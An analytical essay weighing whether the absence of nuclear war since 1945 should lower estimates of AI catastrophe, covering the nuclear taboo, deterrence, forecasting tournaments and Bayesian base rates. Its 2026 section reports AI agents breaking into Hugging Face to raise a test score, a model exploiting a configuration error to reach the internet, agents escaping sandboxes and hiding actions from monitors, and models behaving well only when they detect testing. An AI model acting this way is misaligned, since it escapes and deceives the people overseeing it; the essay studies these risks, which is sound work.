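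Dulles's complaints are good evidence that the taboo had some force, because he wanted the option of using nuclear weapons. A leader's claim to be too moral to use them would be weaker evidence, since he may be flattering himself. A sceptic could still attribute the restraint to prudence, since nuclear war between the superpowers would have been suicidal. Schelling answers that nuclear powers also held back against opponents who had no nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union lost a war in Afghanistan without using them, and Schelling recalls no public discussion that it might. Deterrence may explain part of the restraint in Korea and Vietnam, where America's opponents had a nuclear-armed ally for most or all of the fighting, but it explains very little in Afghanistan.

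This history supports a weaker form of the argument from proof. The mass protests came nearly a decade after the destruction of Hiroshima, when evidence that the weapons could harm people at home frightened them much more than the bombing of distant strangers had.

Other weapons give mixed evidence about whether proof leads to restraint. Armies used poison gas throughout the First World War but did not use it on the battlefields of Europe in the Second. Some of the scientists who built the atomic bomb hoped in June 1945 that public opinion would rule out its use in the same way. But the First World War had also shown what bombers could do, and air forces went on to bomb cities even though politicians of the 1930s had feared bombers at least as much as gas. Proof of what a weapon can do, even when it frightens people, is therefore not enough to ensure restraint.

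### Was it the bomb that kept the peace?

The political scientist John Mueller doubts that nuclear weapons had much to do with the absence of a third world war. In *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), he argues that other things would have prevented one anyway. The Second World War had killed some 50 million people, mostly with ordinary weapons, and people who remembered it did not want another. The United States and the Soviet Union had both won and were fairly content with the result. Soviet doctrine favoured revolution and subversion over direct conquest. Leaders on both sides also believed that a small war could easily grow into a huge one.

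Mueller adds that Stalin had good reason to fear American industry. During the war the United States had sent the Soviet Union over 400,000 trucks and nearly 2,000 locomotives while fighting Germany and Japan itself. Even if Soviet armies had overrun Western Europe, the United States could still have mobilized in safety and worn them down, as it had worn down Japan.

If Mueller is right, Hiroshima contributed little to the peace, and u / v is close to 1. But his case also relies on a demonstration, because the leaders he describes had learned caution from a catastrophe that they and civilization had survived. The fourth step of the argument still holds if the Second World War replaces Hiroshima, since leaders have had no such catastrophe involving AI to learn from.

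Mueller also points out that the First World War was as destructive as the Second for many of the countries that fought it, yet it did not prevent the Second. He thinks Britain, France, the Soviet Union and the United States would probably never have started another such war, but other powers wanted territory. A terrible example therefore produces restraint only if everyone able to cause the next disaster learns from it. That was more likely with two superpowers satisfied with the status quo than it is with several AI companies racing each other, and it would be even less likely if anyone with access to a dangerous model could cause a disaster.

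Mueller's explanation is hard to test, since nobody can rerun the Cold War without the bomb. It also explains the absence of a world war better than it explains why nobody used a nuclear weapon in the smaller wars that took place. In a later essay, *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*, he argues that officials worried too much about the bomb, which is close to what doubters say about AI.

Luck played a part as well. In 1950, when American and South Korean troops were trapped around the port of Pusan, there was public debate about using atomic bombs. The landing at Inchon rescued the troops before anyone had to decide. Schelling suspects that Dulles later saw the Chinese threat to the island of Quemoy as a superb chance to break the taboo, by using small weapons on an invasion fleet far from any civilians, but China didn't invade. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (2025) mentions a plan that advisers gave President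 Kennedy during the Berlin crisis of 1961, with four stages of escalation ending in general nuclear war. Tannenwald, who thinks deterrence is at best an incomplete explanation, grants in *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999) that "sheer luck" played some part. Schelling allows that the whole sixty years may have been "stunning good fortune".

Luck and the taboo probably worked together. Each year without a nuclear attack made an attack harder to order. In 1964 President Johnson spoke of nineteen "peril-filled" years in which no nation had used the bomb against another, and said that breaking this record would be a political decision of the highest order. In 1950 there had been only five such years. Schelling asks whether the tradition could have recovered if Truman had broken it in Korea, and answers that we don't know. If restraint in the early years depended on chance on the battlefield, the proof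 of what the bomb could do was a weaker safeguard than the argument requires. But that would also mean the forecasters' fears were reasonable, so it doesn't help the doubters much.

### The same proof fed the arms race

Leaders who had seen what the bomb could do were reluctant to use it, but they also wanted to own it. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, under which an international body would have controlled the raw materials for bombs and run all dangerous nuclear work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from this history for AI. Several treat the years after Hiroshima as a rare moment when great powers seriously discussed giving up a decisive weapon, because the bomb had made such a strong impression.

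The plan failed anyway. According to the studies Hatz reviews, secrecy, American domestic politics, growing hostility between the powers and worries about sovereignty all weakened support for it, and the Soviet Union saw it as a way to make American dominance permanent. Andrei Gromyko, later the Soviet foreign minister, was certain, looking back, that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Stalin got the bomb in 1949, when American intelligence still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date. Robichaud writes that the two sides still had some 57,000 nuclear weapons at the end of the Cold War.

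International control came late and in a weaker form. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich calls it "too simple" to say that the shock of the bombings convinced leaders to stop the spread of the weapons. She notes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that the first international nuclear authority, the International Atomic Energy Agency, took over a decade to set up. Eisenhower had proposed it as part of a programme to share civilian nuclear technology, and the sharing also brought more countries closer to being able to make bomb fuel. One author in Hatz's review argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the weapons from spreading further.

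The proof may have made nuclear weapons less likely to be used but their use more likely to be catastrophic. The few bombs that existed in 1945 could not have caused a nuclear winter, but the arsenals of the 1980s perhaps could have. A convincing demonstration of a dangerous AI system could similarly alarm the public while showing every government and company what such a system might do for them.

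### Would a smaller disaster teach the same lesson?

Some people who worry about AI have asked whether the world needs an "AI Hiroshima", a survivable disaster terrible enough to make everyone careful. The person who raised the idea in a 2022 online discussion stressed that it wasn't a proposal. They reasoned that a vivid example had probably helped to prevent nuclear war, and that AI might kill everyone before there was a similar example. If so, such a disaster would have happened in more of the futures where humanity survives than one might expect.

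Another participant replied that small mishaps would more likely encourage developers, who would conclude that the system needed a little more work. Each disaster that people recovered from would look like evidence that disasters are recoverable. The participant added that the bomb's builders had gone ahead despite a small and disputed chance of igniting the atmosphere, and that people are probably no more cautious now.

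The Castle Bravo test is a better guide here than Hiroshima because its unexpected yield and fallout were a developer's accident. The developers continued the same series of tests, as the reply would lead us to expect. The public reacted as the first person hoped, and the fallout gave the protest movement its strongest argument. Restraint came slowly, from outside the laboratories. The nuclear powers suspended testing in 1958 and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963, nine years after the accident.

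A slow response was good enough for bomb tests because each test did limited harm, but it would be less useful if AI capabilities grew severalfold in the same number of years. The response also depended on people learning about the harm. Tannenwald describes how the US government withheld information about radiation and made reassuring statements, some of which it knew were false. Scientists and campaigners had to publicize the facts. Companies that run their most capable models privately could hide an accident more easily than a government could hide a fifteen-megaton explosion.

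### Deterring a machine

Deterrence requires an opponent who has something to lose and believes that holding back will save it. Soviet leaders had cities and families, and the Americans knew where to find both. The Soviets could also reasonably expect that if they didn't attack, nobody would attack them.

An AI system that has escaped control may not meet these conditions. Its developers might not know what it values or which computers its copies are running on. A threat to shut it down would work only if the system cared about continuing to run and thought good behaviour would allow that. A company that plans to replace its model within months can't credibly promise to keep it running. The threat would also fail if the system could defeat any attempt to stop it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a better test score, so probably only a threat to lower that score could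 have deterred them.

Schelling saw a version of this problem with people. In 2005 he summed up the common view that nobody could deter terrorists, because "we don't know what they value that we might threaten", or where to find it. He was a little more hopeful, because terrorists would need many skilled scientists and technicians to build a nuclear bomb, and these people would spend months in seclusion with little to talk about except what the bomb was for. He hoped their discussions would lead them to keep it as a threat, since using it would end the influence it gave them. AI could remove this safeguard too. If a model replaced the specialists, one person could build a weapon without convincing anybody.

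Deterrence may still work between the people who build AI. Hatz describes a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modelled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The threat that rivals would sabotage its data centres might stop a state from seeking a decisive lead with superintelligent AI. The nuclear experience is relevant here because the threat is aimed at governments, which can fear an attack and have known locations to target. But the threat has to work before a dangerous system exists. It could make such a system less likely to be built, but it would do nothing about one already out of control. A rival would also have to recognize a dangerous project in time, which is harder than noticing a nuclear test.

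A norm might carry over to AI better than a threat. Schelling remarks that few people in the 1950s expected Soviet leaders to share the Western revulsion against nuclear weapons, yet those leaders came to behave as if they did. Developers can try to train an AI system to rule out some acts, whatever its goal. But outsiders could observe how Soviet leaders behaved in real crises over decades, whereas a model may behave well only because it detects that developers are testing it.

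### What the incidents of 2026 changed

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 partly tests whether a demonstration produces restraint in AI. Nobody died, so it was much closer to a laboratory accident than to Hiroshima. But it was public and embarrassing, and it involved a capability that forecasters had warned about.

The first response was quick. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. According to OpenAI's own, more specific account, *Path to Astra*, the company stopped for two weeks one kind of training, in which models learn by trial and reward before release, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic said in a 31 August post on its alignment and security work that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for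 several weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September, this time halting training of its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI announced this on 23 October, so for three weeks the public had no confirmation that the pause was over.

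OpenAI used the time to cut off its models' internet access and have teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments. Some succeeded by exploiting previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed before it resumed training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The company has also informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

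The companies made a real sacrifice by choosing to pause, and the designers of Castle Bravo did nothing comparable. But the pauses still look more like temporary stops for repairs than like Truman's refusal to drop a third bomb. Each company decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to start again. The pauses lasted days or weeks, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, though perhaps later than it would have without them.

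The White House accord, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, goes further, at least on paper. It is a voluntary agreement on what the administration calls super intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarizes it as internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

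Two months later the accord was still voluntary, but it now had deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) describes a meeting on 3 December between officials and the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX). The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

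Avani Desai, who runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors. Her firm would benefit from stricter rules about who may do these assessments, but her question is reasonable when the audited company chooses and pays its auditor.

Five months is too short to judge the result, because the nuclear taboo took more than a decade to form. So far the demonstration has produced repairs, brief pauses and promises of inspection. None of these has required a company to hold back a finished model for long while a competitor sold a similar one. No law yet obliges the six signatories to keep the promises in the accord.

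## How far the absence of nuclear war should move an estimate of AI risk

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years. People who cite this record against forecasts of AI catastrophe rarely say how much it should count. One can estimate this roughly by working out what the record shows about the danger of nuclear war, and then what it shows about the people who warned of it.

### From 81 years to a yearly risk

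Treat each year since 1945 as a trial in which a nuclear attack either happens or doesn't, with the same unknown chance every year. Dividing 0 attacks by 81 years gives a risk of zero, which can't be right, since it would mean that tens of thousands of warheads posed no danger. Statisticians get round this by spreading their belief over all the possible rates before they look at the data. A convenient way to do so is a Beta(a, b) prior, which works as if one had already seen a attacks and b quiet years. After n more quiet years, the estimated chance of an attack in the next year is

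a / (a + b + n)

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every rate as equally likely at the start, which corresponds to Beta(1, 1). His rule gives a 1/83 chance of a nuclear attack each year, or about 1.2 percent. Beta(0.5, 0.5) puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1, and gives 1/164, or about 0.6 percent. This twofold difference comes entirely from the prior. By 2100, Laplace's rule implies a 47 percent chance of at least one nuclear attack, and the other prior implies 28 percent.

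Neither estimate shows that a 1945 forecast of a 50 percent chance of nuclear attack within 81 years was wrong. That forecast implies a steady risk of about 0.85 percent a year, which lies between the two estimates. The record does count heavily against a forecast of 50 percent per decade, which left only a 0.4 percent chance of reaching 2026 without an attack.

The record is also compatible with a much higher risk than either estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some participants in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used the "rule of three". Under this rule, if something has not happened in n trials, the highest rate that still fits the data reasonably well is about 3/n. For 81 years that is 3.7 percent a year, six times the lower estimate.

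Participants also disagreed about what to count. Most put the base rate of nuclear catastrophe at zero, because the bombings of 1945 killed too few people to meet the tournament's definition. Others counted hostile uses of nuclear weapons and got one or two, while some left out 1945 because they considered a world war exceptional. Counting Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one event in 82 years would triple the lower estimate, to 1.8 percent a year. One team noted that such choices changed its answers by a factor of ten or more.

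All these figures cover only the use link, for an attack of any size.

### What survival shows about the forecasters

Suppose nuclear forecasters warned of a 50 percent chance of doom. One hypothesis is that such warnings are accurate. Another is that the forecasters exaggerate and the true figure is 5 percent. Survival had a probability of 0.5 under the first hypothesis and 0.95 under the second, so for someone who began with even odds,

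P(accurate, given survival) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.95) ≈ 0.34

Trust in the forecasters falls only modestly, from 50 percent to about 34 percent, because both hypotheses made survival fairly likely. Doom was ten times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second, so an observer who outlived it would have raised their trust to 91 percent.

The effect on a risk estimate is smaller. Before the update, someone who heard a new warning of 50 percent would average the two hypotheses and get 27.5 percent. Afterwards, if they trusted the new forecaster as much as the old ones, they would get 20.5 percent.

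A doubter may object that dozens of nuclear warnings all failed, but most of them were about the same war between the same two alliances, so their failures were mostly not independent. Ten independent failures would cut trust in the forecasters to 0.2 percent. Counting all the warnings as a single trial probably goes too far, since some covered different periods. If the Cold War contained three separate periods of danger, each with its own 50 percent warning, trust would fall to about 13 percent.

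Even that is generous to the doubter, because few of the famous forecasters gave probabilities. The main exception is Snow, who said nuclear war was certain if a condition was met. A single failure is enough to refute a claim of certainty, but his forecast failed only if the reader thinks that condition was met.

The lesson also has to apply to AI. Let s be the chance that AI forecasters are accurate or inaccurate for the same reasons as the nuclear ones. If the reasons differ, trust in the AI forecasters stays at 50 percent. The table gives the risk a listener should infer from a 50 percent warning about AI. Before considering the nuclear record, that risk is 27.5 percent.

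| Chance that the lesson carries over (s) | Nuclear record counts as one trial | Three trials | Ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.5% | 10.7% | 5.1% |
| 0.5 | 24.0% | 19.1% | 16.3% |
| 0.2 | 26.1% | 24.1% | 23.0% |

In the bottom row, even ten independent failures barely change the estimate. The value of s therefore matters at least as much as the number of failed warnings. Nobody can measure s, but it should be well below 1, because AI forecasters also have to get the capability link right.

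The absence of nuclear war should probably move an estimate of AI risk at least a little. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that participants who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher ones for nuclear and biological risks. Part of any estimate may therefore reflect the forecaster's general pessimism. The correlation doesn't show whether the more pessimistic or the more optimistic forecasters were right.

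If s is between 0.2 and 0.5 and the nuclear record counts as one to three trials, the estimate falls by 5 to 30 percent of its value. Someone who put the risk of AI catastrophe at 10 percent purely because they trusted the forecasters should lower it to between 7 and 9.5 percent. Someone who reached 10 percent by checking the arguments should lower it less, since the nuclear record is mainly evidence about whom to trust.

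### Near misses

The calculation treats every year without nuclear war alike, although some were much more dangerous than others. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. One team in the tournament wrote that members with higher nuclear forecasts gave more weight to incidents like these.

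Some participants listed the near misses and gave each one a chance of ending in war. If there were ten, a 5 percent chance for each would make the total risk about 40 percent, and a 1 percent chance would make it about 10 percent. The total depends almost entirely on the chance assigned to each incident, which people have to guess. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that forecasters must also judge which incidents qualify, and that governments may still be keeping some secret.

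Simply counting near misses adds little to the estimate. Suppose there were ten and none led to war. With the same Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, the chance that the next one leads to war is 1/22, or 4.5 percent. Ten incidents in 81 years is about one every eight years, which makes the yearly risk about 0.56 percent, close to the 0.6 percent that came from counting quiet years. With thirty incidents it would be 0.60 percent. The estimate barely changes because each extra near miss is another occasion on which war could have started, but also more evidence that such incidents tend to be stopped short of war.

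Details about how close each incident came to nuclear war could change the estimate. If Petrov had believed the alarm, the danger would have depended on how many other people also had to believe it before anyone launched a missile. If no one else had to, the incident was far more dangerous than the 4.5 percent figure implies, but if several officers would have checked independently, it was less dangerous.

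Near misses can also restore some trust in the forecasters. Suppose close calls as bad as these had a 90 percent chance of happening in a Cold War that was as dangerous as the forecasters claimed but that people survived, and a 50 percent chance in a safer one. The close calls would then bring trust in the forecasters back up to 49 percent, almost canceling the effect of survival. A reader who thinks two nuclear-armed rivals would have had such scares in either case should stay near 34 percent.

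### Could anyone have observed the alternative?

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that history makes events that could kill everyone look rarer than they are, because nobody can look back on their own extinction. They focus mainly on natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and huge volcanic eruptions, but people also apply the idea to nuclear war.

Let P be the chance of a catastrophe in some period and Q the chance that humanity survives it. Among the possible histories that still have people in them, the share that contains a catastrophe is PQ / (1 − P + PQ). The true chance, P, is larger than this share by a factor of

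η = (1 − P + PQ) / Q

If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, only one surviving history in eleven contains a catastrophe, so η is 5.5. As Q approaches zero, η grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we cannot use history to estimate with any confidence the probability of an event that would certainly kill everyone. If they are right, the base rate of zero for predictions of human extinction is uninformative, because nobody would survive to record a correct one.

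Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic behind the factor of 5.5 but thinks it is for the wrong question. It can be used to calculate how rare catastrophes will look to survivors if the true chance is known, but we need to estimate the true chance from how rare they look. Our long survival is itself evidence that the chance is low, and Thomas shows that this evidence offsets the correction.

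He explains the mistake with a fishing net. Sarah catches only fish longer than six inches, but her net has six-inch holes, so her catch is no evidence about whether the pond has smaller ones. But if she knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the large holes are good evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though she still couldn't have caught one. She therefore has to consider everything she knows, not just what she could have caught.

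Thomas also imagines Jill, who lives on Mars, where nobody is in danger, and studies Earth's history. She could have found that everyone on Earth had died. When she finds instead that they survived for a very long time, she should conclude that deadly eruptions there are rare. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows the same history. He differs from her only in knowing that he is Jack, which seems a poor reason to reach a different estimate.

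This argument is persuasive but depends on a disputed view of how people should reason about their own place in the world. Some philosophers think our confidence in a hypothesis should depend on how many people would exist if it were true, and Thomas expects this part of his argument to be controversial.

The dispute hardly matters for nuclear war, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors. η can't exceed 1/Q, whatever P is. Nuclear experts in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 8 percent for a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 and 0.55 percent for extinction, which implies that roughly 7 percent of such catastrophes would kill everyone. Q is then about 0.93 and η at most 1.08, so the yearly risk would rise from 0.61 to 0.66 percent. If only histories with survivors count, trust in the forecasters falls to 35.2 percent instead of 34.5. The correction would be large only if almost every nuclear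 war killed everyone. Trust would then stay at 50 percent on the view of Ćirković and his colleagues, but still fall to 34.5 percent on Thomas's.

### Estimates from other threatening inventions

Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, uses a longer record. From a timeline of inventions, he picks those that people at the time might reasonably have feared would cause human extinction. None did. With a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, the chance that the next such invention causes extinction is

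1 / (2 + 2n)

where n is the number of inventions on the list. He gets between 0.6 and 6.3 percent for the first 50 years after an invention appears.

The estimates differ tenfold because he counts the inventions in several ways. The lowest comes from a list of about 81 inventions (by coincidence, the number of years since 1945) and the highest from a list of about seven. Taking nuclear weapons off the list of seven raises the estimate from 6.3 to 7.1 percent, while taking them off the list of 81 barely changes it. By this method, the fact that nuclear weapons have not killed everyone lowers the estimate for AI by less than one percentage point.

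Freitas-Groff warns that the choice of inventions is subjective and that the results depend heavily on the prior. He suggests treating the results as an upper bound, because they ignore other evidence, such as the hundreds of thousands of years that humans have survived. But he also calculates how high the true extinction risk per invention could be before the record's probability fell below 1 percent. For the shortest list, that risk is 49 percent, so seven inventions without an extinction don't rule out a risk of nearly one in two from the eighth.

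His estimates also start from the moment the invention exists, so anyone who applies them to dangerous AI must still multiply them by the chance that such AI is developed.

Other comparisons give very different answers. Freitas-Groff gives most weight to what happened to animals when a much more intelligent species appeared. About half of all large land animal species died out after humans spread around the world, although he also divides such figures by eight because the other great apes caused no extinctions. A comparison with known threats such as asteroids gives a risk of less than 0.06 percent in 50 years. Combining all his comparisons, he puts the chance of extinction from AI by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. The choice of comparison therefore affects the estimate far more than the nuclear record does.

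### What forecasters think of the two risks

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. It brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. The organizers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The median forecasts were as follows.

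| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts on the subject | Experts' figure ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear weapon kills over 1,000 people by 2030 | 4% | 4.5% | 1.1 |
| Nuclear catastrophe by 2100 | 4% | 8% | 2 |
| Nuclear extinction by 2100 | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |

The two groups' estimates were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI, measured in percentage points. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, but both groups thought AI was at least five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. AI's lack of demonstrated capabilities didn't lead even the more sceptical group to rank it below nuclear weapons on extinction.

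The smallest figures deserve caution. In a related survey of the public, asking for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage lowered the estimates about a millionfold. An employee of the institute thought this affected the tournament's participants less, because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Also, only 13 nuclear experts answered the long-range questions, and only four answered the question about 2030.

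Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that experts and superforecasters debated for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group materially changed the other's views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups performed about equally well on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

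In the newest comparable survey, run from 19 May to 10 June 2026, both experts and superforecasters thought a major harmful event caused by AI was more likely than not by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Such an event would fall far short of extinction, so the result can't show whether the 2022 medians for extinction have risen. In a February 2026 survey, 59 people prominent in work on existential risk and AI safety gave a median of 25 percent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. That outcome is broader than extinction, and the respondents had chosen to work on the problem, so their median is a poor guide to what experts in general believe.

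### Does demonstration explain the agreement?

The nuclear rows of the table partly support this explanation. The groups almost agreed on whether someone will use a nuclear weapon, where forecasters had 77 years of history to work from. Both medians imply a risk of about half a percent a year, close to the 0.6 percent from the survival calculation. The groups differed by a factor of two on catastrophe and by a factor of 7.4 on extinction, which depends on untested models of nuclear winter. The gap on extinction was almost as large as the one for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the groups may have disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of conflict. Earlier published estimates of the risk of extinction or a similar disaster from nuclear war also vary widely, from 0.005 to 1.58 percent, even though it is proven that a nuclear bomb can destroy a city.

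Doubt about how capable AI will become explains part of the disagreement over AI risk. Superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimates of extinction when asked to assume that artificial general intelligence or something similarly transformative would arrive by 2070. One superforecaster guessed that about half of the disagreement came from different views of how powerful AI would become this century. But four times the superforecasters' original estimate of 0.38 percent is only about half of the experts' 3 percent, and the experts would presumably have raised their estimate under the same assumption.

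New capabilities might not settle the argument. The participants most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-term indicators. If both sides expect much the same events over the next few years, seeing them happen will give neither side much reason to change its mind.

The choice of participants may also explain some of the gap. About 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about AI. This could have widened the disagreement over AI more than the one over nuclear war, because the movement's views on AI are further from the mainstream.

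Asking the same people the 2022 questions again would help to separate these explanations. Since then, AI agents have broken into a real company, and models have taken over simulated networks that earlier models could not. If demonstrations bring forecasters together, the two groups' estimates for AI catastrophe should now differ by less than the factor of 5.6 in 2022. They should still disagree about extinction, because no one has demonstrated that either technology can cause it.
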